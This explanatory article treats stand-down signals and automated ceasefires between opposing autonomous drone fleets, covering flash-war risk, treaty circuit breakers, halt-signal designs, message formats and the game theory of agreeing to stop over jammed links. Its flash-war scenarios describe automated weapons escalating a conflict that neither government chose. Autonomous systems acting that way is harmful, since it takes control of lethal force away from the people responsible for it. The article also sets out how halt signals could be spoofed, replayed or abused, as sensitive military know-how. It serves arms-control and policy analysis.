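# Stand-down signals and automated ceasefires between opposing autonomous forces

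## What a stand-down signal is and where the idea came from

A stand-down signal is a machine-readable message that orders autonomous weapons to stop attacking and that both sides' systems can recognise. An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This wording closely follows the common definition given by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. A stand-down protocol is the full set of rules for sending, authenticating, obeying, checking and ending a stand-down. Proposals for parts of such a protocol go back to at least 2014. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any military has fielded such a system. A secret one is possible, but it would be hard to hide from the enemy because the enemy's weapons would have to recognise the signal.

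Suppose two neighbouring states each keep several thousand armed drones along a disputed border. One night, high wind blows a patrol drone across the line, and the other side's drones shoot it down. The first state's software treats the loss as an attack and sends the nearest drones against whatever fired. The other side sends up more drones to meet them. Ten minutes later, several hundred drones are fighting along forty kilometres of front, and the officers' maps are out of date before they can read them. The two governments speak by telephone. They agree that the fighting began with a drone blown off course, and both want it to stop.

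Both governments have decided to stop the fighting, but they have no means of halting both fleets at about the same time. Each can order its own drones home over the command link, the radio connection between a weapon and the people or computers that direct it. But both sides are jamming, which means drowning out the other's radio signals with noise so that receivers cannot read them, and some of the drones took off with no link at all. If one government's order gets through first, it pulls its force back in front of an enemy that is still shooting. If the order never arrives, that government seems to have broken its word within a minute of giving it.

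*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a much larger version of this story, with many millions of drones on the borders between hostile nations. Leaders who want to look tough tighten their defence policies and write them straight into the drones' software. Then one boundary violation sets off an automated response that crosses a deeper boundary, which sets off another response, and so on.

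Autonomous weapons are already in use. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten drones that identified their own targets killed at least two soldiers. In July 2026, a Russian drone with orders to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station failed to clear a building and killed three Ukrainian civilians. It had no link to an operator, so a stop order probably could not have reached it. These drones were attacking people and fuel tanks, however, and nobody has yet reported two large autonomous forces reacting to each other at machine speed.

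### Flash wars and circuit breakers

A runaway exchange of this kind is called a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. That day the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9 percent, most of it within minutes, and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished before prices largely recovered that afternoon. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton describe the crash in *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law in 2025. In their account, a large sale of futures contracts came first. High-frequency trading algorithms then amplified the decline by passing the falling contracts rapidly back and forth, and human investors who saw the fall made it worse by selling too. *Preventing a flash war* calls the algorithms the primary drivers of the crash but concedes that its definitive cause is still unknown. The episode is therefore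 better evidence that automated systems can act too fast for their supervisors to control than it is evidence about which system to blame.

The military version can happen without a malfunction. Brown, Gould and Hamilton compare it to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Escalation may be the best immediate move for a system whose goal is to win the current engagement. If the enemy's system escalates for the same reason, each move makes sense on its own, but the result is a wider war that neither government chose.

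People are too slow to interrupt fighting between autonomous forces. A simple human reaction takes roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds, and a judgement about lethal force can take seconds, according to *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026), a campaigner's working paper that draws on laboratory studies. Since at least the 1980s, warships have carried missile defences with an automated mode for attacks that arrive too fast for a crew to handle. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he expects machine control to expand from this narrow use to whole fronts.

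A flash war can start without fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which the United States and China stumble into a limited nuclear exchange although neither has deployed such weapons. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, who have a similar concern, imagine a system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and gives commanders a few options and a few minutes to choose. Officers in that position may simply take the system's advice. A stand-down signal addressed to weapons would stop the shooting in such a crisis, but it would not stop the system from advising commanders.

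No flash war has happened, so the case that one could happen rests on an analogy, some fiction and a plausible account of incentives. Scharre thought that large-scale war at machine speed might take several decades to arrive, mainly because militaries are slow to adopt new ways of fighting. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that autonomous systems could deprive leaders of the time for sustained thought that keeps them from using nuclear weapons, but it allows that automation might also give them more time. The flash-war argument seems strong enough to justify designing a way to stop such a war, but far too weak to predict how often anyone would need it.

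After the crash of October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when the major indices move too quickly. After 2010, the markets added breakers for individual stocks. Scharre compared markets with battlefields in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), noting that battlefields lack these fail-safes, and said more bluntly on the podcast that "there's no rough way to call timeout."

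An exchange can halt trading during a panic because it has authority over its traders. It sees every trade on its own market, so it can measure the panic and decide when the limit has been reached. It can enforce the halt without anyone's cooperation, because a trade needs the exchange to match a buyer with a seller, and it later announces when trading resumes. A trader who dislikes the pause loses little, since everyone else has stopped too. No one has this kind of authority over two opposing armies. Each army sees only part of the battlefield and controls only its own weapons, and an army that pauses alone may lose the war.

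### The proposal for a treaty-mandated breaker

Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that a traditional circuit breaker is impractical in combat because combat has no central control. In place of an exchange that can halt trading, they propose an "escalation metric" that combines measurable signs that a conflict is growing, such as the increase in the number of combatants, the spread to new fronts and the diversity of weapons in use. Arms treaties would require a breaker tied to this metric in all military AI systems. If the fighting escalated too rapidly, the breaker would activate across every autonomous weapon and every AI system that advises commanders, on all sides, and would temporarily pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance and reconnaissance would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening while they decided what to do.

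They acknowledge that an aggressor could stay just under the threshold and take what it wants while the breaker restrains the defender. They answer that the metric should capture subtler forms of aggression and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. They also accept that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats, which they consider acceptable if it keeps a skirmish from becoming a war. The first half of this answer is weak because a rule that lets the defender shoot back requires someone to decide who the defender is, and in the border case both governments would claim to be the defender.

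A bigger gap is that the proposal makes nobody responsible for measurement. Counts of enemy combatants are estimates, so two armies that run the same formula on their own sensor data will get different answers, and the army with the higher number will pause first, alone. A losing side might even open a small new front to trigger a halt and gain a rest. The proposal also doesn't explain how the halt would reach weapons under jamming or how a weapon would know that a halt was genuine. It cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for international cooperation, but that body inspects sites and oversees the destruction of stockpiles, which is a very different task from switching off weapons in the middle of a battle.

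The treaty is not close either. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the relevant UN convention agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument on autonomous weapons, after some states objected to the word "negotiate" (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). One part of the plan could start without a treaty. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want the Pentagon's AI office to simulate escalation and test breakers against it. These simulations would at least show whether any metric can distinguish a runaway skirmish from an ordinary offensive.

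### The "codified key" and the end of hostilities

In the older proposal, Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, designed a safety switch for autonomous weapons and hoped that it would suggest how to deactivate them when hostilities cease. The switch runs on "codified keys", which are data records rather than cryptographic keys. The weapon generates one whenever it senses a target. Each record includes the weapon's identification number, the target's apparent status (hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined), a time-stamp, the sensor readings and the weapon's remaining fuel. The record then invokes one of fourteen switching rules, which determines whether the weapon attacks, holds off, disarms itself or prompts a human operator to carry out the attack.

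Under Rule 11, which deals with the cessation of hostilities, the weapon works with a command centre to establish from its time-stamps that a ceasefire timetable has come into effect. The paper covers this in one line, but the idea is useful because a weapon that already carries a clock and the timetable needs no message when the ceasefire begins, so there is no message to jam. The method suits two governments that agree on Monday to stop at noon on Thursday, but it helps much less if they decide to stop ten minutes into a fight, with their drones already in the air.

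Musandu's design covers only one side's weapons and command centre, and it lacks most of what a stand-down between enemies would need. The paper does not specify who may change the timetable, how a weapon would check that a change was genuine, or what happens when a straggler opens fire on a weapon that has stopped. A straggler is a weapon that keeps attacking after the agreed time because it did not receive the stop order or failed to obey it. Another of the fourteen rules requires a weapon to attack an aggressor. If one record invokes both that rule and the ceasefire rule, the result is a "key clash", and the weapon cancels any action it has not yet carried out and waits for a new record. On a literal reading, a weapon under fire from a straggler would go on waiting. That might be the right behaviour in a ceasefire, but it seems unintended.

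### Related ideas with similar names

Several existing proposals resemble the stand-down signal. The closest is a machine-readable successor to the red cross. *A next generation protective emblem* discusses a marker that the software in autonomous weapons could recognise, and considers encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. Both this marker and a stand-down signal depend on a weapon acting on a message from outside its own chain of command. But the marker would protect only particular people and would not stop the rest of the fighting.

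The UN expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft, would have states ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner" or carry mechanisms to destroy or disable themselves, but it has no provision for a signal that an enemy could send. For nuclear crises, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends new hotlines that would cover incidents involving AI. Hotlines connect people, and in the border case the telephone call was the part that worked. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) discusses a "digital ceasefire", which is a different subject because it would extend ordinary ceasefires to hostilities that the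 parties conduct by digital means.

### What the message has to survive

A stand-down signal would change the problems facing the two governments in the border case. The signal travels by radio, and both armies are jamming radio, so it may not get through. A more skilled enemy could also spoof the signal, which means sending a false one that receivers take for genuine. A single spoofed transmission could make the other side's drones stop fighting.

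The usual defence against forgery is a digital signature. The sender keeps a secret key, which is a very long number, and gives out a matching public key. Software combines the message with the secret key to produce a short code, which is the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message and came from the holder of the secret key, but cannot use the public key to forge a new one. A drone can therefore verify an enemy's signal without its own side being able to fake one. A shared password would not allow this, because each side would need to know it to check the other's messages and could then use it to forge them.

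Signatures don't prevent jamming or replay, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. Last month's stand-down order still carries a valid signature today, so the weapon needs a way to tell a new order from an old one, such as a date or serial number inside the signed message.

Any stand-down between opposing forces, whether a metric, a timetable or a telephone call sets it off, has to get through the same steps:

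1. The two sides settle what the signal orders and who may send it, including whether the enemy alone can stop a weapon or whether its owner must also consent.
2. They agree on the moment to stop, over links that may lose their messages.
3. The weapons, or the command systems behind them, establish that the order is genuine and current.
4. The order gets through jamming to weapons that are already on their way.
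5. The weapons obey it and enter a safe state, such as holding fire, returning, landing or destroying themselves.
6. Each side checks that the other has stopped, allows for stragglers, and knows when the stand-down ends.

Governments would also have to be willing to build a stand-down system, and generals would be hard to persuade to accept a halt that an enemy can help trigger. Much depends on the third step, because a weapon that accepts a forged stop order is worse for its owner than one with no stop function.

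## Choosing who may send the signal and what it orders

In the border case, State A is the government whose patrol drone the wind carried across the line, and State B is the other government. Before anyone can build a signal, the two states have to decide whose message an armed drone will obey. In a direct halt, the drone obeys a stop message signed by the enemy alone. In a joint halt, it obeys only a message that both sides have signed. In a relayed request, the enemy's message goes to the drone's own command system, which decides whether to issue its own stop order. In a third-party halt, a neutral body signs or releases the message.

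### Direct halt

With a direct halt, State B can stop State A's weapons without asking anyone in State A. It transmits one signed message, and every drone that receives it checks the signature and stops, so the process could take seconds. The message is also likely to arrive, because a drone attacking State B is usually closer to State B's transmitters than to State A's, and State B has good reason to switch off its jammers while it transmits.

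State B could abuse this power without forging a signal. Suppose State A's drones have found State B's artillery column on an open road. State B could send a halt, drive the column under cover and let the halt lapse. The rules could limit the damage, for instance by allowing each side two ten-minute halts a year, or by making the message bind the sender's own weapons as well. But State A's drones would have to stop before State A could see whether State B's had stopped too, so State A would have to trust State B when State B had the most to gain from cheating.

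Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids feigning an intent to negotiate under a flag of truce, and customary law forbids misuse of the white flag, according to *distinctive or protective emblems signs and signals*, an entry in an online guide to humanitarian law. A halt signal sent only to save an artillery column looks like the same kind of trick. Its sender could argue that a radio message is not a flag, so a treaty on stand-down signals should explicitly extend these bans to them.

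### Joint halt

In a joint halt, neither government can stop the other's weapons alone. State A can always order its own drones to stop, but State B's signature proves to State A that State B has committed itself to the same text, with the same area and times. Requiring both signatures also prevents a thief who steals State A's key from using it alone to halt State A's drones.

The speed of signing depends on the slower government. It could take seconds if the leaders have already agreed by telephone and their software has drafted the text, or an hour if an official has to wake a minister first.

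Whoever signs second has an advantage. Once State A has signed and sent its copy, State B can complete the message whenever it likes, so it might wait until its next wave of drones has struck. It could also send the completed message to State A's drones and withhold it from its own. Setting a fixed start time and an early expiry for State A's offer makes delaying less useful. A neutral body could also collect both signatures and release the completed message to everyone at once, but State A would still have to trust State B to pass the order on to its own weapons.

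### Relayed request

With a relayed request, State B asks State A to stop its drones but can't stop them itself. State A's command system decides whether to agree and, if it does, sends the drones an ordinary stop order in its own codes. Relaying the request takes longer than a direct halt because it adds a decision and a second transmission, and the order can't reach drones that have lost their link to State A.

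State B could send requests it does not mean, to make State A's officers hesitate or to measure how quickly they react. The bigger danger is that State A will set its software to accept every valid request automatically to save time. State B would then regain the power of a direct halt, at least over the drones that State A can reach. As long as State A keeps the decision for itself, though, it needs to trust only its own command system, and its weapons don't have to read enemy messages.

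### Third-party halt

A neutral body that signs the stop message can halt both sides, and neither side can halt the other. It could act in seconds if the governments have authorised it in advance and it has its own sensors, but it is very slow if it has to negotiate each halt.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, negotiates each local ceasefire at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia holds in southern Ukraine. On November 25, 2026, the plant lost its last external power line and fell back on diesel generators. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reported that by the next day the agency was working with both governments on a ceasefire for repairs. It began nine days later, on December 5. *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs* (Hyatt, 2026) counts it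 as the ninth that the agency has brokered there. Some of the nine days may have gone into preparing the repair crews rather than bargaining. Even so, the delay was long for a plant that had already had eight ceasefires, and two drone fleets could destroy each other in far less time.

An enemy could mislead the neutral body with false sensor reports, put pressure on its staff or steal its key, which would be a valuable target because it can stop both armies. The two governments also have to agree on the body. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes a protective sign that autonomous weapons could read, compares certificates signed by trusted organisations, the method that secures web browsing, with a blockchain that needs no such organisation. It acknowledges that a political problem remains, because parties with opposing interests have to reach a decision and some will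 overrule others.

The relayed request seems the most likely starting point, because it requires the least change to the weapons and gives the enemy the least power. The joint halt looks better for drones that have flown out of their own command's reach, because State B's transmitters can deliver the message to them, though only after State A has signed it.

### The Whiteflag Protocol's cease-fire request

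Part of a format for relayed requests already exists. The Whiteflag Protocol is an open standard for messages in disaster and conflict zones. It is meant for every party to a conflict and designed to work without a trusted third party. It stores messages on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers copy and that nobody can alter unnoticed. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists the protocol's nine message categories. For example, protective signs cover hospitals, aid convoys and the white flag, and danger signs cover minefields.

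The list of Whiteflag messages includes a cease-fire message under "request signals", alongside requests for access to an area. The list gives only examples, but none of them is an order to cease fire. Of the four designs described here, Whiteflag offers only the relayed request.

If State B posted a request at 02:10, the permanent record would prevent State A from later denying that the request existed, although it would not prove that the right officer had read it. A government that fears looking weak could encrypt the request so that only the enemy can read it.

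Whiteflag is less suited to drones in flight. A drone under jamming cannot consult a blockchain, and Bitcoin, one of the networks Whiteflag can use, adds a new block only about every ten minutes. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* puts Whiteflag at level 5 on a nine-level readiness scale, meaning that it works technically but still needs operational trials. Whiteflag Protocol's *Whiteflag API* is working software that connects other applications to the blockchains, so two governments could at least try out cease-fire requests between their command centres.

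### What the message needs to contain

In October 2026 President Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" between Russia and Ukraine. President Zelenskyy said on October 13 that Ukraine had not struck Russian refineries or other energy facilities for two days. On October 14 Russian missiles hit all three of Kyiv's combined heat and power plants. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that day that the ceasefire "has not been specified" and that nobody could therefore accuse Russia of breaking it. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported these statements in *Kremlin Says It Cannot Break Trump’s Energy Ceasefire*.

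Peskov may simply have wanted an excuse. A more precise text would have taken that excuse away, though it would not have made Russia want to stop. A halt that needed both sides' signatures would also have spared Ukraine two days of stopping alone, because without Russia's signature the message would have had no effect on either side's weapons.

Emergency alerts are a good model for the contents of a stand-down order. Like a flood warning, the order must identify a sender, a place and a period, and it may need an update or a cancellation later. *Wire-format Alerting for Risk Notification* (Koga, 2026) proposes a compact signed alert, called WARN, that simple devices can read over unreliable networks, though it is one person's draft and not a standard.

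**Issuer.** The message should identify its issuer and show who gave the issuer the authority to send it. Suppose a brigade commander in State B arranges an hour's pause to collect the wounded. If the message does not identify him as its issuer, State A may think State B's whole army has halted and treat shelling by a neighbouring brigade as a violation. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for machine-readable versions of signs such as the red cross, where one body may display the sign but another may have to authorise it.

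The message should state the area it covers. Otherwise, State A may stop its drones only along the forty kilometres where the fighting began, while State B stops its drones everywhere. When State A then bombs an airfield 200 kilometres to the south, State B will call it a betrayal. Even with a clear boundary, the two sides could disagree about a drone that hovers outside the area and fires at a target inside it, so the text should cover the positions of both the weapon and the target.

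WARN describes an area as a circle or a shape with three to eight corners, which is rather crude for a winding border. It also requires devices that cannot determine their location to pass the alert on anyway. A stand-down could use a similar rule, under which a drone that has lost satellite navigation acts as if it is inside the area.

**Classes of weapon.** Some drones have a human pilot until the last few hundred metres, when software locks on to the target and finishes the attack. If State A counts these as autonomous weapons but State B does not, State B will keep flying them after a message that orders only "autonomous weapons" to stop. The two governments need to agree on a list of weapon types and decide whether it includes jamming and cyberattacks.

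*Toward a Digital Ceasefire?* (Dewan, 2025) describes a debate that the Paris Peace Forum and the digital-rights group Access Now held on a similar choice. Some participants thought a "digital ceasefire" covering all digital hostilities was too ambitious and preferred one limited to purely cyber operations, which would exclude bombing by self-guided drones. The report proposes no message format and leaves the parties to decide which hostilities to cover, based on what they can agree on, implement and monitor.

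Two governments could sign the narrower digital ceasefire alongside a stand-down for drones, but both agreements could easily leave out jamming. If State B stops its drones but keeps jamming, State A cannot tell its own drones that the two governments have extended the halt. The stand-down should at least forbid jamming the channel that carries its signals.

**Start time.** The ceasefire at Zaporizhzhia began "at 6 a.m.", according to the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026) gives the time as 0300 GMT, which was 6 a.m. in Moscow but 5 a.m. in Kyiv. If a message omits the time zone, one army could stop an hour before the other even though both are following the text. WARN avoids this problem by counting seconds on a single universal clock.

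**Expiry.** State B may think it has agreed to pause for a few hours of talks, while State A thinks the halt lasts until further notice. When State B resumes its attacks that afternoon, State A will believe that State B has broken the ceasefire. A halt could end at a set time or when it has served its purpose. At Zaporizhzhia the purpose was to repair a power line, with an IAEA team observing, and Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reported crucial repairs complete the same day. But ending a halt this way requires someone to declare that the work is finished, and a set time avoids the need for that judgement.

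**Exceptions.** Some of State B's drones will not receive the order and will keep flying. If State A shoots one down and the order has no exception for interceptors, State B can call that an attack. A broad exception for "self-defence" is just as bad, because each side will describe its next strike as defensive. A workable rule would let a defender destroy the weapon that is attacking it, but not the launcher, the command post or anything else supporting that weapon.

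Under this rule, State B might still shoot down a stray patrol drone by mistake, but State A's software could not strike back at whatever fired. The message should also set a short grace period after the start, during which attacks by stragglers do not count as violations.

Stand-down messages need sequence numbers because they can arrive out of order. Suppose the two governments agree to stop until 04:20 and then extend the halt to 06:20, but jamming delays the first message and a drone receives the extension first. Without numbers, the drone may treat the original message as the current order and end its halt at 04:20. Under WARN's rules, a receiver drops any message whose number is not higher than the highest it has already seen for that event. A cancellation also needs a higher number, and the receiver must keep a record of it for a while so that a late copy of the original cannot reactivate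 the alert.

**Rule for ending.** WARN's cancellations take effect immediately. That is sensible for a flood warning but dangerous in a stand-down, because State B could end the halt without notice and attack State A's drones while they are still holding fire. If neither government can end the halt early, a government that discovers cheating has to wait for the halt to expire. A compromise is to let either government end the halt early after giving notice. The rule should also state that the end of a halt permits commanders to resume fighting but does not itself order any weapon to attack.

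### A sample message

The following message would stop the fighting in the border case through a joint halt. Times are in UTC, and the figures are illustrative.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Joint halt; live, not a test |
| Number | Event 17, message 1 |
| Issuers | The general staffs of State A and State B, each with its government's authority |
| Area | A strip reaching 30 km to either side of the border, from marker 12 to marker 31, at all heights; covers every listed weapon inside the strip and every attack by one on a target inside it |
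| Weapons | Armed drones, self-guided munitions and armed ground robots on the agreed list, including those that a human steers for part of the way |
| Order | Start no attack, break off any attack under way and enter the agreed safe state; do not jam the stand-down channel |
| Start | 14 March 2027, 02:20:00 UTC |
| Grace period | Until 02:30:00 UTC |
| Expiry | 04:20:00 UTC |
| Exceptions | A defender may destroy a weapon that is attacking it, but may not strike the launcher or any other target |
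| Ending | Both sides may extend the halt with a higher-numbered message; either side may end it early with 30 minutes' notice; no weapon resumes attacks without a new order from its own command |
| Signatures | State A and State B; the message has no force without both |

The halt lasts only two hours so that neither government risks much by signing, and they can extend it if it holds.

Most of these words would not be sent by radio. The drone would instead receive short codes for the area, the weapons and the exceptions, and look them up in a codebook both governments had agreed on beforehand. Fainchtein and colleagues similarly require every digital emblem's specification to state what the emblem means and how a system that finds it should behave. A complete WARN alert with no optional parts takes 132 bytes, about as much as a short text message, and nearly half of that is the signature.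 A second signature and its key number would bring the total to 200 bytes.

Most of the negotiation would therefore be over the codebook. Dewan describes a view that ceasefires should impose few duties, because a short list is harder to violate. The sample message is already long by that standard. Dewan also expects that negotiators would usually attach digital rules to an existing ceasefire agreement as an annex, since this requires fewer new arrangements than a separate agreement. State A and State B have no ceasefire agreement when their drones start shooting, so they would need to have signed a separate codebook in peacetime.

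## Agreeing on the moment to stop over an unreliable link

Suppose State A and State B signed their codebook in peacetime, and their drones are now fighting along the border. Both governments would accept a halt at 02:20, but neither wants to stop alone. At 02:10 State A sends State B a proposal to halt, over a link where jamming can block any message.

State A does not know whether its message arrived, so it waits for State B to confirm. State B confirms, but it does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and it knows that State A will not stop without it. State B therefore waits for State A to acknowledge the confirmation. State A does so, but then does not know whether its acknowledgment arrived.

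Two forces trying to agree on a moment to stop over an unreliable link face the coordinated attack problem. In the original story, two divisions of an army camp on hills above an enemy in the valley. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit the problem to the computer scientist Jim Gray, who described it in 1978. The same logic applies to a ceasefire because acting alone is disastrous in both cases.

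### Why more confirmations do not help

Suppose the two governments want a rule which guarantees that either both sides stop or neither does. If no message gets through, both keep fighting. No such rule can ever produce a halt, and the proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose the rule does sometimes produce a halt, and take the case in which it does so after the fewest delivered messages. Say that number is five.
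2. The side that sent the fifth message stops without knowing whether it arrived, because no later message came back. It would therefore stop even if the fifth message had gone missing.
3. The rule guarantees that both sides stop or neither does, so the other side must also stop when the fifth message goes missing.
4. Both sides then stop after only four delivered messages, which contradicts the choice of five as the fewest.
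5. The same argument works for any number above zero, and with zero messages both sides keep fighting. So the rule never produces a halt.

The result holds even when every message arrives, because each side must allow for its last message being lost. Letting one side stop late doesn't help either, since Halpern and Moses proved that no protocol can guarantee even that the second general will eventually follow the first.

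Two forces can't guarantee that they will stop at the same moment over an unreliable link, because that would require common knowledge of the moment to stop. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each "everyone knows" is one level of knowledge, and each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite exchange reaches them all.

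Halpern and Moses proved that if a protocol never lets one of two generals attack alone, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. They also proved that if any message may be lost, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. Together these results rule out the attack. They leave one exception, a shared clock, which matters for ceasefires. If both generals can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

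Uncertain delays cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose every message arrives, but takes either no time or one second, and carries no time-stamp. State A must wait a second to be sure that State B has the message, State B must wait another second to be sure that State A is sure, and so on without end. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, argue that this shows the usual definition of common knowledge is too strict. They propose one that ties knowledge to events instead of instants. When State A sends the message, it knows that State B, on receiving it, will know that State A knew, and so on. Under their definition, a note sent by carrier pigeon becomes common knowledge even if the flight takes seven or eight hours, provided that pigeons always arrive. Jamming removes that guarantee, so their definition handles delayed messages but not lost ones.

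### When stopping without certainty is rational

Governments rarely wait for certainty, and Halpern and Moses note that a protocol that works with high probability is easy to design. But even when messages are very likely to arrive, the two sides can fail to coordinate if they confirm them in the wrong way. Ariel Rubinstein showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), where two players receive many confirmations and still cannot coordinate.

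The game can be recast as a ceasefire. State A's cabinet is deciding whether to approve a halt, and State B puts the chance of approval at 80 percent. If the cabinet refuses, State A keeps fighting and sends nothing. If it approves, State A's computer sends a message, and each side's computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until one is lost. Each message has a 5 percent chance of being lost. Each government then looks at how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to stop fighting.

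If the cabinet has approved the halt, continuing to fight is worth 0, a joint halt is worth 1 to each side, and stopping alone is worth −9. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses the same pattern of payoffs for the two generals. The numbers here are illustrative.

| | State B stops | State B keeps fighting |
|---|---|---|
| **State A stops** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −9, B gets 0 |
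| **State A keeps fighting** | A gets 0, B gets −9 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

With these payoffs, a government should stop only if it is at least 90 percent confident that the other will. Neither government ever stops, even though the computers send an average of twenty messages before one goes missing.

State B receives nothing if State A's cabinet refuses, which has a probability of 20 percent, or if the cabinet approves but the first message is lost, which has a probability of 4 percent (5 percent of 80). When State B has received nothing, the chance that State A refused is therefore 20 out of 24, or 83 percent, so State B keeps fighting.

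If State A sends its first message and hears nothing back, either the message was lost (5 percent) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (5 percent of the remaining 95, or 4.75 percent). The first explanation is slightly more likely, at 51 percent, and if it is correct, State B will keep fighting. State A is far short of 90 percent confidence, so it keeps fighting too.

State B can reason the same way if it has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than State A's reply, and State A keeps fighting if it has received no confirmation. The same reasoning applies after every further message, so the two sides fight on even after fifty confirmations. The result also holds when the loss from stopping alone is smaller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version in which the loss from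 acting alone is only twice the gain from success. Morris (2000) found in *Faulty Communication* that the result holds without neatly timed messages too.

The remedy is to switch off the confirmations. Suppose State A sends one message and stops, and State B stops if it receives the message. State A has a 95 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 5 percent chance of losing 9, for an average gain of 0.5, so stopping is better than fighting on. When State B receives the message, it knows that the cabinet approved and that State A is stopping, so it stops too. If the cabinet approves, the halt succeeds 95 percent of the time.

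If the loss from stopping alone is M times the gain from a joint halt, Morris and Shin show that one message is enough as long as its chance of going missing is below 1/(M+1). Here M is 9, so the limit is 10 percent. Heavy jamming would easily push the chance of loss above that, but State A could send copies. If each copy has an even chance of getting through, sending five reduces the chance of losing all of them to about 3 percent. This assumes the copies fail independently, but a jammer that blocks one will often block all five, so State A should spread them over different frequencies and routes.

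Confirmations do harm in this game because each government reconsiders after the messages stop, and a missing confirmation gives it a reason to hesitate. Morris and Shin point out that this problem disappears if both sides commit in advance to a rule such as "stop once one message gets through". Drones could be programmed to follow such a rule without reconsidering, but each government can rewrite its own software in secret, so the other has to trust it or find a way to inspect the code.

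Lederman (2017) objects in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* that these models predict failure in cases where it would be rational to coordinate. He blames the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. This seems right about people, since two officers who had exchanged fifty confirmations would probably stop. Software that calculates its best move against an enemy doing the same might not, which is a good reason to give it a simple rule instead.

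The payoff table also generously assumes that State A gains nothing by shooting at drones that have already stopped. If destroying State B's idle fleet were worth 3 to State A, it would keep fighting whatever it expected State B to do, even over a perfect link. The mathematics of lost messages applies only when both governments really want to stop.

### Why the last to sign can wait

A joint halt needs two signatures, and State B can hold State A's signature for a while before adding its own. This is a case of what cryptographers call fair exchange, in which two parties want to swap signatures so that either both get the other's or neither does. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) describes an obstacle that Even and Yacobi found in 1980. In a simple exchange, a single message takes its receiver from being unable to work out any of the other side's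 signature to having all of it. One side has to receive its decisive message first, and it can then stop sending.

A better link does not remove this obstacle. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible without a party that everyone trusts in advance, even when messages arrive on a reliable schedule.

Two governments without such a party could release their signatures gradually. In the protocol of Even and colleagues, the two sides take turns revealing their secrets bit by bit. If one goes silent, each can compute what is still missing, and the side that has revealed one bit more has about twice as much work to do. This is nearly fair if both sides have similar computing power, as the protocol assumes. Suppose State B goes silent when it needs ten more seconds of computing, and its computers are a thousand times faster than State A's. State A then needs more than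 five hours, and the two-hour halt expires before it finishes.

A trustee removes the need for equal computing power, but if it has to handle both signatures every time, every halt depends on reaching it. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol that involves the trustee only if one side cheats or crashes, and that lets either side force a prompt and fair end to the exchange without the other's help. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* describes a similar judge, who does not need to keep records and can be fair between parties with very different computing power.

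Keeping the trustee in reserve has a drawback, however. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, proves that in every such protocol, a side that waits before calling the trustee gives its opponent an advantage. In the paper's example, a stockbroker with a buyer's signed order looks for cheaper shares while the buyer waits for her signature, and cancels if she finds none. Similarly, if State A waits sixty seconds before calling the trustee, State B has up to sixty seconds to see whether its drones hit their targets and then decide whether it wants the halt. State A should therefore wait only a few seconds, or send everything through the trustee from the start.

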